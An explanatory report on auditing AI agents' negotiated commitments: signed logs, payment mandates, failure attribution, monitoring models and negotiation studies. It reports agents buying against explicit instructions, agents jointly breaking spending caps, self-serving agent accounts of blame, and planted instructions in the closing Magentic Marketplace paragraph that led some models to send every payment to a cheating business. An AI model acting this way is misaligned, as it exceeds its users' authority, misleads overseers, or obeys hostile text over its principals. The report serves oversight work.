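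Evidence needs the most care. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism* treats reported work as fulfilled only after the party that requested it has verified the evidence, and weak evidence doesn't by itself prove a violation. But the requesting party may have a motive to dispute the work. Lab A could deny that Lab B's operator ever came, and so keep both the benefit of two hours' work and its Wednesday session. The operator's login at the microscope is better evidence than Lab A's word.

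### Signatures and chained hashes

The record also has to survive people who would like to change it. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a text. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. The microscope's booking system could combine them as follows:

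1. The system puts the agreed form into one fixed layout, since "300" and "300.0" would have different hashes. UCP, a shopping standard for agents, requires this step.
2. Lab A's checking program signs the form. The secret key stays in that program, where the agent can't use it.
3. Lab B's checking program signs the form together with A's signature, so its approval covers exactly the terms that A signed. UCP nests signatures in a similar way.
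4. The system adds the form to its log as entry 57 and computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash: *h*₅₇ = hash(*h*₅₆, entry 57).
5. Every evening the system sends the newest hash to all three labs, which keep it.

If someone at the facility later changes 300 credits to 250, the labs' signatures will no longer match the text. A login record may have no signature, but changing it would still change that entry's hash and every hash after it. Whoever runs the log could recompute all of these hashes in seconds, so the chain offers little protection against them unless someone outside holds a copy of the last hash. The labs have copies from the evening message, and these would differ from the recomputed hash.

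These measures don't guarantee that an entry is true. If a colleague borrowed the operator's badge, the log preserves a false login. An entry that never reached the log also leaves no gap in the chain, so each lab should get a signed receipt for everything it submits. Lab A's signature proves that its program approved the deal, but not that anyone in the lab wanted it.

### Knowing which agent made the promise

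A signature can identify lab A, but lab A may run several agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to tell them apart. These are part of what the paper calls *agent infrastructure*, which means systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact with others. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers.

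An *agent ID* would identify one running instance of an agent. The model's name isn't enough, because labs A and B may use the same model with different instructions. *Identity binding* would link the instance to a person or organisation accountable for it, and *certification* would attach claims that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use. If two of lab A's helpers promise the same Wednesday session to different labs, their IDs would let the manager trace both promises to the agent that started the helpers. Ordinary login tokens can't do this across several services because each service issues its own.

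Chan and colleagues acknowledge that thieves can steal an ID and that a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. They cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

*Commitment devices* enforce promises as well as recording them. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until both sides deliver. A smart contract does something similar in software. It could release lab B's credits automatically, but it would still need a reliable record of whether the operator came on Monday. For the microscope, a manager with access to the login records would probably work just as well.

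### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies have gone furthest in building such records. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google announced with the donation that version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away.

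In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed digital document that authorises a purchase or payment. An *open* mandate sets limits in advance, much like lab A's written limits, and a *closed* mandate covers a specific order.

| Document | What it proves | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user approved limits on what the agent may buy | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent within those limits, authorised this order | The merchant |
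| Open Payment Mandate | The user approved limits on the payment, such as a budget | The company that supplies the payment details, and the card network where one is involved |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent within those limits, authorised this amount for this order | The same companies, and the merchant's payment processor |

Suppose a scientist in lab A sends an agent to buy sample grids for at most $200 and then goes home. The agent drafts the two open mandates. Before leaving, the scientist reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. Both mandates contain the agent's public key so that only this agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

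The agent finds a shop, which returns a signed description of the order. The agent then signs the closed mandates, each of which contains a hash of that description. If the shop changed the price afterwards, the hashes would no longer match. Ordinary code then compares the order with the limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids leaving these checks to a language model and treats the agent as a potential attacker. The shop and the payment companies send back receipts containing hashes of the mandates they accepted or rejected. In a dispute, someone can combine the documents to establish what each party saw.

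The specification also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Otherwise it could spend the same $200 twice. This rule only works if the agent follows it, so the company that supplies the payment details should also keep count, since it sees both requests.

AP2 covers the final order but not the negotiation before it. It has no rules yet for a shopping agent that delegates to another, and it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the documents or how a user can retrieve them. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how users give consent, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent defines how that consent becomes evidence that others can verify.

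### A charge that matches no task

Most agents still shop through an ordinary account, which leaves a gap in the records. Luitel (2026) described this gap in August in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

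The cause is a standing permission the user granted weeks earlier, which lets the agent's software access the retailer account, including checkout. Today's restriction exists only in the provider's system, so the retailer cannot enforce it.

In Luitel's remedy, the provider turns the request into limits that other systems can check and signs a record tying those limits to the user's account, the agent and this one task. Every request then carries a random task reference, which each company includes in its records. The retailer checks the limits before it accepts an order, and each company stores its records so that later changes are detectable. The lab's booking system could use the same method when a scientist wants an agent to look for free sessions without booking any.

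AP2 has some of these parts, and it would have stopped the shirt purchase if the retailer had required AP2, because the agent had no signed permission to buy. But AP2 relies on the agent to turn the user's request into limits. An agent that misread the request could draft permission to buy one shirt for up to $30. If the user approved it without reading, as many of Claude Code's testers approved dangerous commands, the purchase would pass every later check. Luitel therefore wants the provider to keep the user's original wording as well, so an investigator can compare it with the limits.

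Official standards may take a while to cover the outside agents that a retailer has to deal with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a plan for work on agents' identity and permissions, but its initial effort covers agents inside organisations. Luitel notes that NIST has postponed work on agents from untrusted outside sources.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

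Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), previously a discussion draft, in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. By August, the Senate had referred it to its commerce committee.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (June 2026) would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for its user and to show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete. NIST would have 180 days to find or write technical standards, including standards for auditable records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the introduced bill still requires real-time auditable records. The firm also observes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent legally binds its user or who pays when the agent exceeds its authority.

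These duties would help a shopper find out what an agent did, but they would help the other side of a negotiation much less, because the draft gives only the user the right to see the records, and a user who has deleted an awkward exchange can't produce it. Luitel adds that the draft doesn't expressly require evidence linking the records of different companies, so the shirt dispute could still happen. The draft also covers only agents on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which excludes the microscope's booking system.

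The bill's prospects look poor. In September Warner told Reuters that a set of safety protocols was probably all that Congress could pass in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. No action on S. 5051 has been reported since the referral, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### What full records cost in privacy

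A complete record of a negotiation is also useful to people who should not see it. If lab B could read a year of lab A's offers, it would learn how high A bids when its samples are about to spoil, which A's agent must withhold under its mandate. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity logs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting and which services they use most. Linking agents to named people also makes it harder to stay anonymous, which can put whistleblowers at risk. Even Luitel's random task reference lets companies connect a person's activity across services, so he wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

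The records can be useful without everyone seeing them. AP2 requires an agent to disclose only the limits that a company needs for its check. At the microscope, the shared log could hold just the agreed terms and the evidence of fulfilment. Each lab would keep its own offers and mandates, and put only their hashes in the shared log. If A later had to prove that its limit on Sunday was 400 credits, it could show the manager the mandate, and the manager could confirm that its hash matched the one in the log.

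A plain hash would not hide the limit well. If B knew the rest of the text and guessed that the limit was a whole number up to 1,000, it could hash all 1,000 versions in less than a second and see which one matched. Lab A should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it. AP2 requires a random element in the merchant's signature to guard against the same kind of guessing.

This arrangement also lets A delete the mandate and the random number without breaking the chain. The remaining hash is then useless to a reader. The labs might agree to delete private logs 90 days after the last related commitment ends. A shorter period would expose less, but a lab that discovers in June that its agent has been overpaying since January will need January's offers to find out why.

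## Auditing the commitments

The signed log records what each agent promised, but someone has to compare those promises with the mandates and with what happened at the microscope. Mandates are private, so each lab either checks its own agents' promises against its mandates or shows the mandates to an auditor all three labs trust. The facility manager can do most of the remaining checks with the shared log and the microscope's records.

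### Five tests on six lines of the log

1. *Completeness.* Start from the microscope's login records and look for a commitment behind every use. An auditor who starts from the log will never find a booking that bypassed it.
2. *Authority.* Compare each commitment with the mandate that was in force when the agent made it.
3. *Consistency.* Sort the commitments by session and by operator hour, and look for anything that a lab promised twice.
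4. *Fulfilment.* Wherever the condition of a commitment came true, look for evidence that the result followed by the deadline.
5. *Attribution.* For each fault, find the agent, program or person that caused it, and the step where it happened.

Here are six lines from one week. Labs B and C had booked the sessions they give away in earlier deals.

| No. | Promise | In return for | What the records show |
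|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | The facility gives lab A the Monday morning session | 380 credits | A paid and used the session |
| 72 | Lab B gives lab C its Tuesday morning session | 280 credits | C paid and used the session |
| 73 | Lab B gives lab A its Tuesday morning session | 300 credits | A paid, but C was using the microscope |
| 74 | Lab C gives lab A its Thursday morning session | 260 credits | A paid and used the session |
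| 75 | Lab A lends lab B an operator on Wednesday from 9:00 to 11:00 | 80 credits | B paid, but no operator logged in |
| 76 | The facility gives the visitor the Friday morning session | Nothing | The visitor used the session |

The login records show four runs, on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, and each has a matching line, so the completeness test finds no gaps. An unmatched fifth run would have meant that someone had booked by phone or an agent had another way into the system.

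Line 74 fails the authority test. Lab A's mandate allows 400 credits for a session before Thursday but only 200 for a later one. The lab spent 940 credits in total, within its budget of 1,000, so checking only the total would have missed the breach.

Lines 72 and 73 fail the consistency test because B sold the same session twice. Line 75 fails the fulfilment test because B had paid and A still owed it an operator. Line 73 also fails the fulfilment test, but only because of the double booking, so the auditor should count that fault once.

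Working out who was responsible for each mistake takes more work. Lab A's checking program should have refused line 74, but its records show that it counted Thursday as an early day. Although the agent made the offer, whoever wrote that rule is responsible for the mistake. In the double booking, the agent IDs show that two of B's helpers sold the session a minute apart. B's main agent had given both of them the same list of sessions to sell. For line 75, every message in the exchange was correct, but nobody told the operator about the promise A's agent made on Tuesday afternoon.

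A log can pass all five tests even if it records many bad bargains or prices that the agents fixed between them, so these need separate checks.

### How many commitments to check

A program can run the consistency test on the whole log in seconds. A person needs several minutes per commitment to judge whether a swap served a lab's goals or whether the evidence of fulfilment is any good, so the auditor may have to work from a random sample.

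Suppose 2 percent of commitments are breaches. One commitment drawn at random is sound with probability 0.98, and *n* of them are all sound with probability 0.98ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one breach, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The auditor has to check 149 of the 600 commitments in a five-day week. At four minutes each, this takes about ten hours, compared with 40 hours for all 600.

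The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. An auditor who notices only 70 percent of them faces an effective breach rate of 1.4 percent and needs to sample 213 commitments. At a breach rate of 0.1 percent, the sample grows to 2,995 commitments, which is everything the agents agree to in 25 days.

A breach rate of 2 percent or more would probably have shown up in a sample of 149, but a clean sample doesn't rule out breaches elsewhere in the log.

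### When a random sample misses the problem

Suppose one of the week's 600 commitments lets a processing job overwrite the only copy of some images. A sample of 149 has a 25 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every commitment that could cause a large loss and sample only the rest.

Linked deals are a worse problem, because each may look sound alone. The sample has only about a 6 percent chance of containing both halves of a given double booking. In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), the linked deals are payments that several service agents make to an unhappy customer. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together the payments exceed the company's cap. The customer is satisfied and the task counts as complete, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

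Ma and colleagues built this case as a simulated workflow with five service agents and a finance agent that reviews the larger requests. A program adds up the payments in the ledger to check whether they exceeded the cap. Across this and other simulated workflows, they found that reasonable steps by single agents repeatedly broke organisation-wide rules. They call this an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents' work met and how that contributed to the violation. If there isn't enough evidence, they leave the case undecided, which is a good rule for the labs too.

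The remedy is to sample something larger than a single commitment. The auditor can choose a microscope session at random and review every deal that involves it, or choose a lab at random and total its deals for the week. The auditor should choose after the week has ended, so that no agent can know in advance which deals will go unchecked.

### Fixed rules outside the agents

A program that checks every commitment avoids the sampling problem, at least for faults that someone can write down as a rule. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a program that compares each handoff between agents with a written contract before the next agent receives it. The program doesn't use a language model, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict. In one insurance trial, the agents were about to pay €1,310 on a claim when the contract allowed €810, and the program halted the work before the payment.

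Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including invoicing, hospital triage and insurance claims, with errors planted in the data. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six. It then emerged that some of the scoring programs had credited Maat for any early halt, whether or not there was an error to stop. Elina read all 94 halts by hand:

| What the halt stopped | Halts |
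|---|---|
| A planted error | 45 |
| A genuine error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| A claim that the agent could not decide and rightly passed on | 1 |
| Correct work | 35 |

Of the halts, 37 percent were false alarms. In 22 of these, Maat carried over heightened suspicion from earlier trials, required proof of where the data came from, and then failed to recognise the proof the agents supplied. In eight, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as missing work. If the false alarms count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. Where Elina could trace the halts to real errors, scores rose by 8 to 29 percent in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth.

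Elina withdrew the original claim and has since repaired the rules, but has tested the repairs only on saved outputs. All the trials used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a different model might make these errors more or less often.

The correction is more useful to the labs than the original result would have been. Lab A's program made the same kind of mistake when it counted Thursday as an early day, and a fixed rule repeats its mistake every time. Before letting a rule block anything, the lab should run it on past deals known to be good and count how many the rule would have stopped. Maat has a mode for this that records its findings and lets the work continue.

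### An auditor that judges each step

Fixed rules can't detect when an agent has misread an offer. A language model monitoring the negotiation might, and could flag the mistake before the deal closes. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a small model to do this kind of monitoring. After every step of a run, the model uses only what has happened so far to either let the agents continue or stop them and identify the faulty step and the agent responsible.

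The model learns to look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang and colleagues collected about 2,300 runs, some sound and some faulty. They first trained the model on pairs of transcripts, one ending just before the decisive error and the other ending with it. They then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

On runs held back from training, the small model scored 66.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and wrong locations, while the best rival, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6. The small model also raised far fewer false alarms, interrupting 2.4 percent of sound runs compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43.2 percent.

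False alarms matter because most negotiations are sound. Suppose each of the microscope's 120 daily commitments comes from its own negotiation and 2 percent go wrong. The small model would interrupt about three sound negotiations a day. Even if it caught every bad one, more than half of its alarms would be false. The manager could handle five alarms a day, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would add about 50 false ones.

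Nobody knows whether these rates carry over to bargaining. The test runs were maths problems, coding tasks and multi-step research questions, which have right answers. A bad deal may contain no decisive error, because an agent can lose a little in each of twenty rounds. The model also scored lowest (48.7) on the research questions, which are probably closest to a negotiation.

### How accurately models find the agent and step at fault

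MAST, a classification published by Cemri, Pan and colleagues in 2025, can help an auditor decide what to look for after something has gone wrong. It sorts failures in systems of several language-model agents into 14 kinds, in three groups. According to Elina, the current version attributes 44.2 percent of failures to the design of the system, 32.3 percent to misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, and 23.5 percent to poor checking of the work. These shares may be quite different when the agents work for rivals, who have reasons to withhold information. MAST also doesn't identify which agent failed in a given case.

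Researchers use two scores, defined in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), to measure how well a method traces a failure to its source. *Step accuracy* is how often the method finds the exact step that caused the failure. *Agent accuracy* is how often it names the right agent. Naming the agent is easier because an agent speaks many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that step accuracy is markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compares.

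The usual test of methods for tracing failures is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with the faulty agent and step marked. When it appeared in 2025, the best methods identified the agent with 53.5 percent accuracy and the step with 14.2 percent. AgentForesight's model has since scored 73.1 and 57.7 percent. However, 57.7 percent is 15 out of 26, while several rivals' scores are fractions of 43, so the scores may leave out runs in which a model raised no alarm. The comparison may therefore make AgentForesight's model look better than it is.

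The newest figures depend heavily on whether the failures were planted or natural. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the steps of a failed run by the words and word fragments in them, such as a tool's name or part of an error message. On 6,257 runs with planted errors, the method found the exact step 90.9 percent of the time. An auditor of a real log faces natural failures, and on 218 runs of that kind the method found the step 27.1 percent of the time. Two trained rivals did worse on the same runs, at 18.8 and 11.0 percent. The gap between planted and natural failures may arise because planted errors leave recognisable traces in the wording and because 218 runs are few for a method to learn from.

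*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at each handoff whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, to distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one example, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error remains in the final answer. Across 1,228 failed runs in five sets, checking handoffs found the faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole transcript. On three of the sets, checking only the 13 to 23 percent of handoffs that seemed to matter worked at least as well as checking all of them.

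That distinction is what the auditor needs for lab B's double booking. Both helpers passed on an error that was already in their lists.

Long records are confusing and expensive to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and gives the model only the steps that contributed to it. In tests that included 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, it was only about two to three percentage points more accurate than its most accurate rival, but it used 66 to 90 percent fewer tokens. A lab could therefore investigate more of its failures for the same money.

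The method identifies the correct step only 27 percent of the time, so an auditor who acts on its first answer will usually correct the wrong thing. The answer is still a sensible place to start reading. All these methods also need the complete transcript, but each lab sharing the microscope holds only its own part.

### Replaying the incident

Instead of guessing from the transcript, an auditor can take out a message, run everything again and see whether the harm still occurs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build their method on this. The agents sign every message and list the earlier messages that it acts on, and the system seals the record against changes. Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grades each message in the set:

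grade = 1 ÷ (messages in the set + messages that the test must hold fixed)

Suppose labs A and B both cancel the visitor's booking, and either cancellation would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so the smallest set of cancellations whose removal changes the outcome contains both, and each gets a grade of ½. In the double booking, removing either sale would have prevented the conflict, so each sale gets a grade of 1. The grades measure how much each message mattered, and they don't have to add up to 1.

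A party can cause harm without being at fault, so Audita also checks whether each party broke a duty that it could have kept by looking at its own messages. Lab B's helpers each had a list showing the Tuesday session as free to sell, so they caused the conflict but broke no duty. The main agent had given the same session to both helpers, so it is at fault, provided that someone had written down a duty not to do so. When Du and Chen kept the facts fixed and changed only the duties, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 percent of cases, so the labs should agree on the duties before anything goes wrong.

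Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models that solved school maths problems. They measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the true one. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The "true" division used the same definition of responsibility as Audita, which gives Audita an advantage over methods that use a different definition.

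The result for accidents doesn't depend much on that definition. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. A manager who asks a chatbot which lab was to blame will probably be given a name even if no lab was at fault.

Audita can also grade an omission, such as the message that lab A's agent never sent to the operator. And it limits what a dishonest agent can achieve with a genuine signature. In all 600 simulated attacks, the dishonest agent made an innocent party a real cause of the harm, but Audita never found that party at fault.

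The main obstacle is replaying the agents' runs. An exact replay needs the same model versions and settings. A lab that rents its model from a provider may be unable to get these, in which case repeated runs can give only a statistical answer. The rival labs would also have to let someone rerun their agents with their private mandates. On Who&When, whose runs nobody can repeat, Audita named the right agent 40.8 percent of the time, no better than the language-model judges. All its successes so far come from simulations and test problems.

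### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that asking the agents what happened, though easier, would be of little use. The researchers paired 800 agents in a foraging game. Each agent chose one of nine places, and places with more food carried a higher risk from a predator. The pair ended up halfway between its members' choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

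Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. The gap between credit and blame was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 for people.

An auditor could learn little from these reports about whether an agent had considered its partner. Among people, those who gave more weight to their partner's results were also less self-serving when they assigned credit and blame, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to an insignificant −0.04 once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

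This is one study of one older model, Llama-3.3-70B. A correlation of −0.25 is also weak, so people's reports would not be much of a guide either. The agents in the game had no reason to mislead anyone, but lab B's agent may have instructions to protect B's credits. The auditor can still ask an agent for an explanation, as long as it leads to something the auditor can check. If lab A's agent writes that it told the operator at 16:45, the auditor should look for the message.

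### The argument that some responsibility has no owner

The attribution test assumes that the responsibility for a fault belongs to someone. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that in some groups of people and agents, no legitimate way to assign it exists. It sets four requirements:

1. *Attributability.* Only parties whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
2. *Foreseeability.* No party's share exceeds the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
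3. *Non-vacuity.* At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

The argument also needs a loop that contains people and agents. Suppose lab A's scientist changes the agent's instructions after every reply. A's agent then makes an offer to B's agent, whose answer goes back to the scientist, so the scientist and the two agents form a loop.

The paper scores an agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that comes from its own policy instead of human guidance by the fraction of its internal state that the others can't predict. If the less autonomous of the two agents scores 0.7, the paper infers that nobody in the loop can predict the loop's results with a probability above 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Foreseeability then limits each member's share of the responsibility to 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9. By attributability,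 nobody outside the loop can take the rest, because this outcome depends only on the loop. Completeness requires the shares to total 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility has no owner.

In general, a loop of *k* members with a lowest autonomy score of Λ has this problem when

*k*(1 − Λ) < 1, or Λ > 1 − 1/*k*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. According to the paper, more auditing can remove it only by making the agents more predictable and so less autonomous.

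The arithmetic is correct, so everything depends on the premises, and several of them are doubtful in practice.

The loop exists only if the scientist steers the agent during the talks. According to the paper, the problem doesn't arise when people review the agents' output and the agents don't adapt to the review within the same decision. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a lab whose scientist only approves or refuses a finished deal, however autonomous its agent is.

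The premise that nobody outside the loop affected the outcome will rarely be true. The facility manager chose the protocol and could have refused the booking, and the agent's provider trained the model. Either could be responsible for the missing tenth.

The limit of 0.3 on prediction doesn't follow from the paper's reasoning. It rests on how little information each member has about what the others will do, but an outcome can be easy to predict without that information. If nine negotiations in ten end in a sale, a prediction of a sale has a 0.9 probability of being correct. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the base rate, but the final limit omits it. At most, the limit applies to unusual outcomes.

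Foreseeability is also a strange way to assign responsibility for unlikely outcomes. If lab B knowingly used an agent with a 5 percent chance of selling a session twice, B could bear at most 5 percent of the responsibility when that happened. Most people would say B took the risk and should answer for the whole outcome. The law often goes further and holds employers liable for employees' mistakes that the employers could not have predicted.

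Two parties can each be fully responsible, so responsibility doesn't have to be divided between them, as completeness assumes. Courts can make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole loss, a rule that the paper cites in support of completeness. Audita's grades don't add up to 1 either. The contradiction disappears if the labs accept shared responsibility of this kind.

As first described, none of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. The hospital system scores 0.175 and the trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67, and the government office has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only in a revised example where its agents have more autonomy. The scores are assumptions, since nobody has measured them in a real deployment. A test on 3,000 randomly generated groups showed only that the program matches the formula, so it provides no evidence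 about real groups.

The theorem shows that the four requirements can conflict, but the labs can decide in advance which to give up. Foreseeability is the best one to give up. If each lab answers for its agents' promises whether or not its scientist could have predicted them, lab B owes lab A 300 credits for the Tuesday session, and the auditor doesn't need to work out which helper was to blame before lab A gets its credits back.

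## Checking whether an agent got its principal a good deal

A commitment can pass all five audit tests and still be a bad bargain. Suppose a session is worth 900 credits to lab A and 500 to lab B, which holds it. A's agent buys it for 820 credits, and A's mandate allows that price. A gains 80 credits and B gains 320, so the joint gain is 400 and A's share of it is

(900 − 820) ÷ (900 − 500) = 80 ÷ 400 = 20 percent.

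Whether that is a poor result depends on what B could have got elsewhere. If lab C had offered B 800 credits for the session, B would have refused anything less from A. A and B would then have had only 100 credits to divide, and A's agent would have got 80 of them.

Lab A can't calculate its share of the gains from the deal on its own, because Lab B keeps its reserve value private. Lab A's scientist sees only that a session worth 900 credits cost 820, and may be satisfied with that.

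### Project Deal

In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents got worse prices and seemed not to notice. The 69 participants each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that participants later exchanged the goods their agents had traded. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real, and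 that the models had differed, only after completing a survey about all four.

The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
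| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a participant roughly 12 or 13 percent on a typical deal. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

Participants rated fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, but deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages. The rankings don't have that problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus agent's results and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey can't rule out that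 some noticed a difference, but a lab that relies on its scientist to complain may not learn of a bad deal for a long time.

A deal can be bad even when the price is fair. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He presumably had little use for a second one, but comparing prices would not have flagged the purchase. Anthropic saw it partly as a sign of how well the agent had guessed his taste.

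The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading with colleagues, so their results are a poor guide to how strangers would fare. The price comparisons cover only items that sold. If the Opus agents were better at finding promising buyers and sellers, the comparisons may overstate Opus's skill at haggling.

Both models also came from the same provider. Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Stronger models created more joint gain and made fewer outright mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

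The split of the gain between buyer and seller depended more on the provider. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 percent when selling to other providers' models. A lab that mostly sells sessions should therefore test an agent as a seller, whatever its scores on other tasks.

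The division depended most on the level of patience each side was assigned in the instructions, which fits Rubinstein's result that the side in a hurry gets less. Here the agents knew each other's assigned patience. Lab A can tell its agent to bargain as if the lab could wait, but that will help less if Lab B knows that Lab A's samples are spoiling.

### Magentic Marketplace and the first offer

An agent can also get a poor deal by ignoring a better one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study deals from search to payment. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger markets had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

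Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

customer's gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, and a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives a gain of $22. A restaurant that charges $15 but has no outdoor seating gives a loss of $15.

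The best possible result was for every customer to buy from the cheapest suitable business. When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. As the list grew from three businesses to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

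The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in such a market would gain more from buying faster software than from cutting its prices.

The figure may not show how often an agent would pass up a better offer. In a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. Bansal and colleagues do suspect that early acceptance explains part of the damage from long lists, since the first offer is more likely to be bad when the list is longer.

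In some tests, businesses also cheated in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the more aggressive planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

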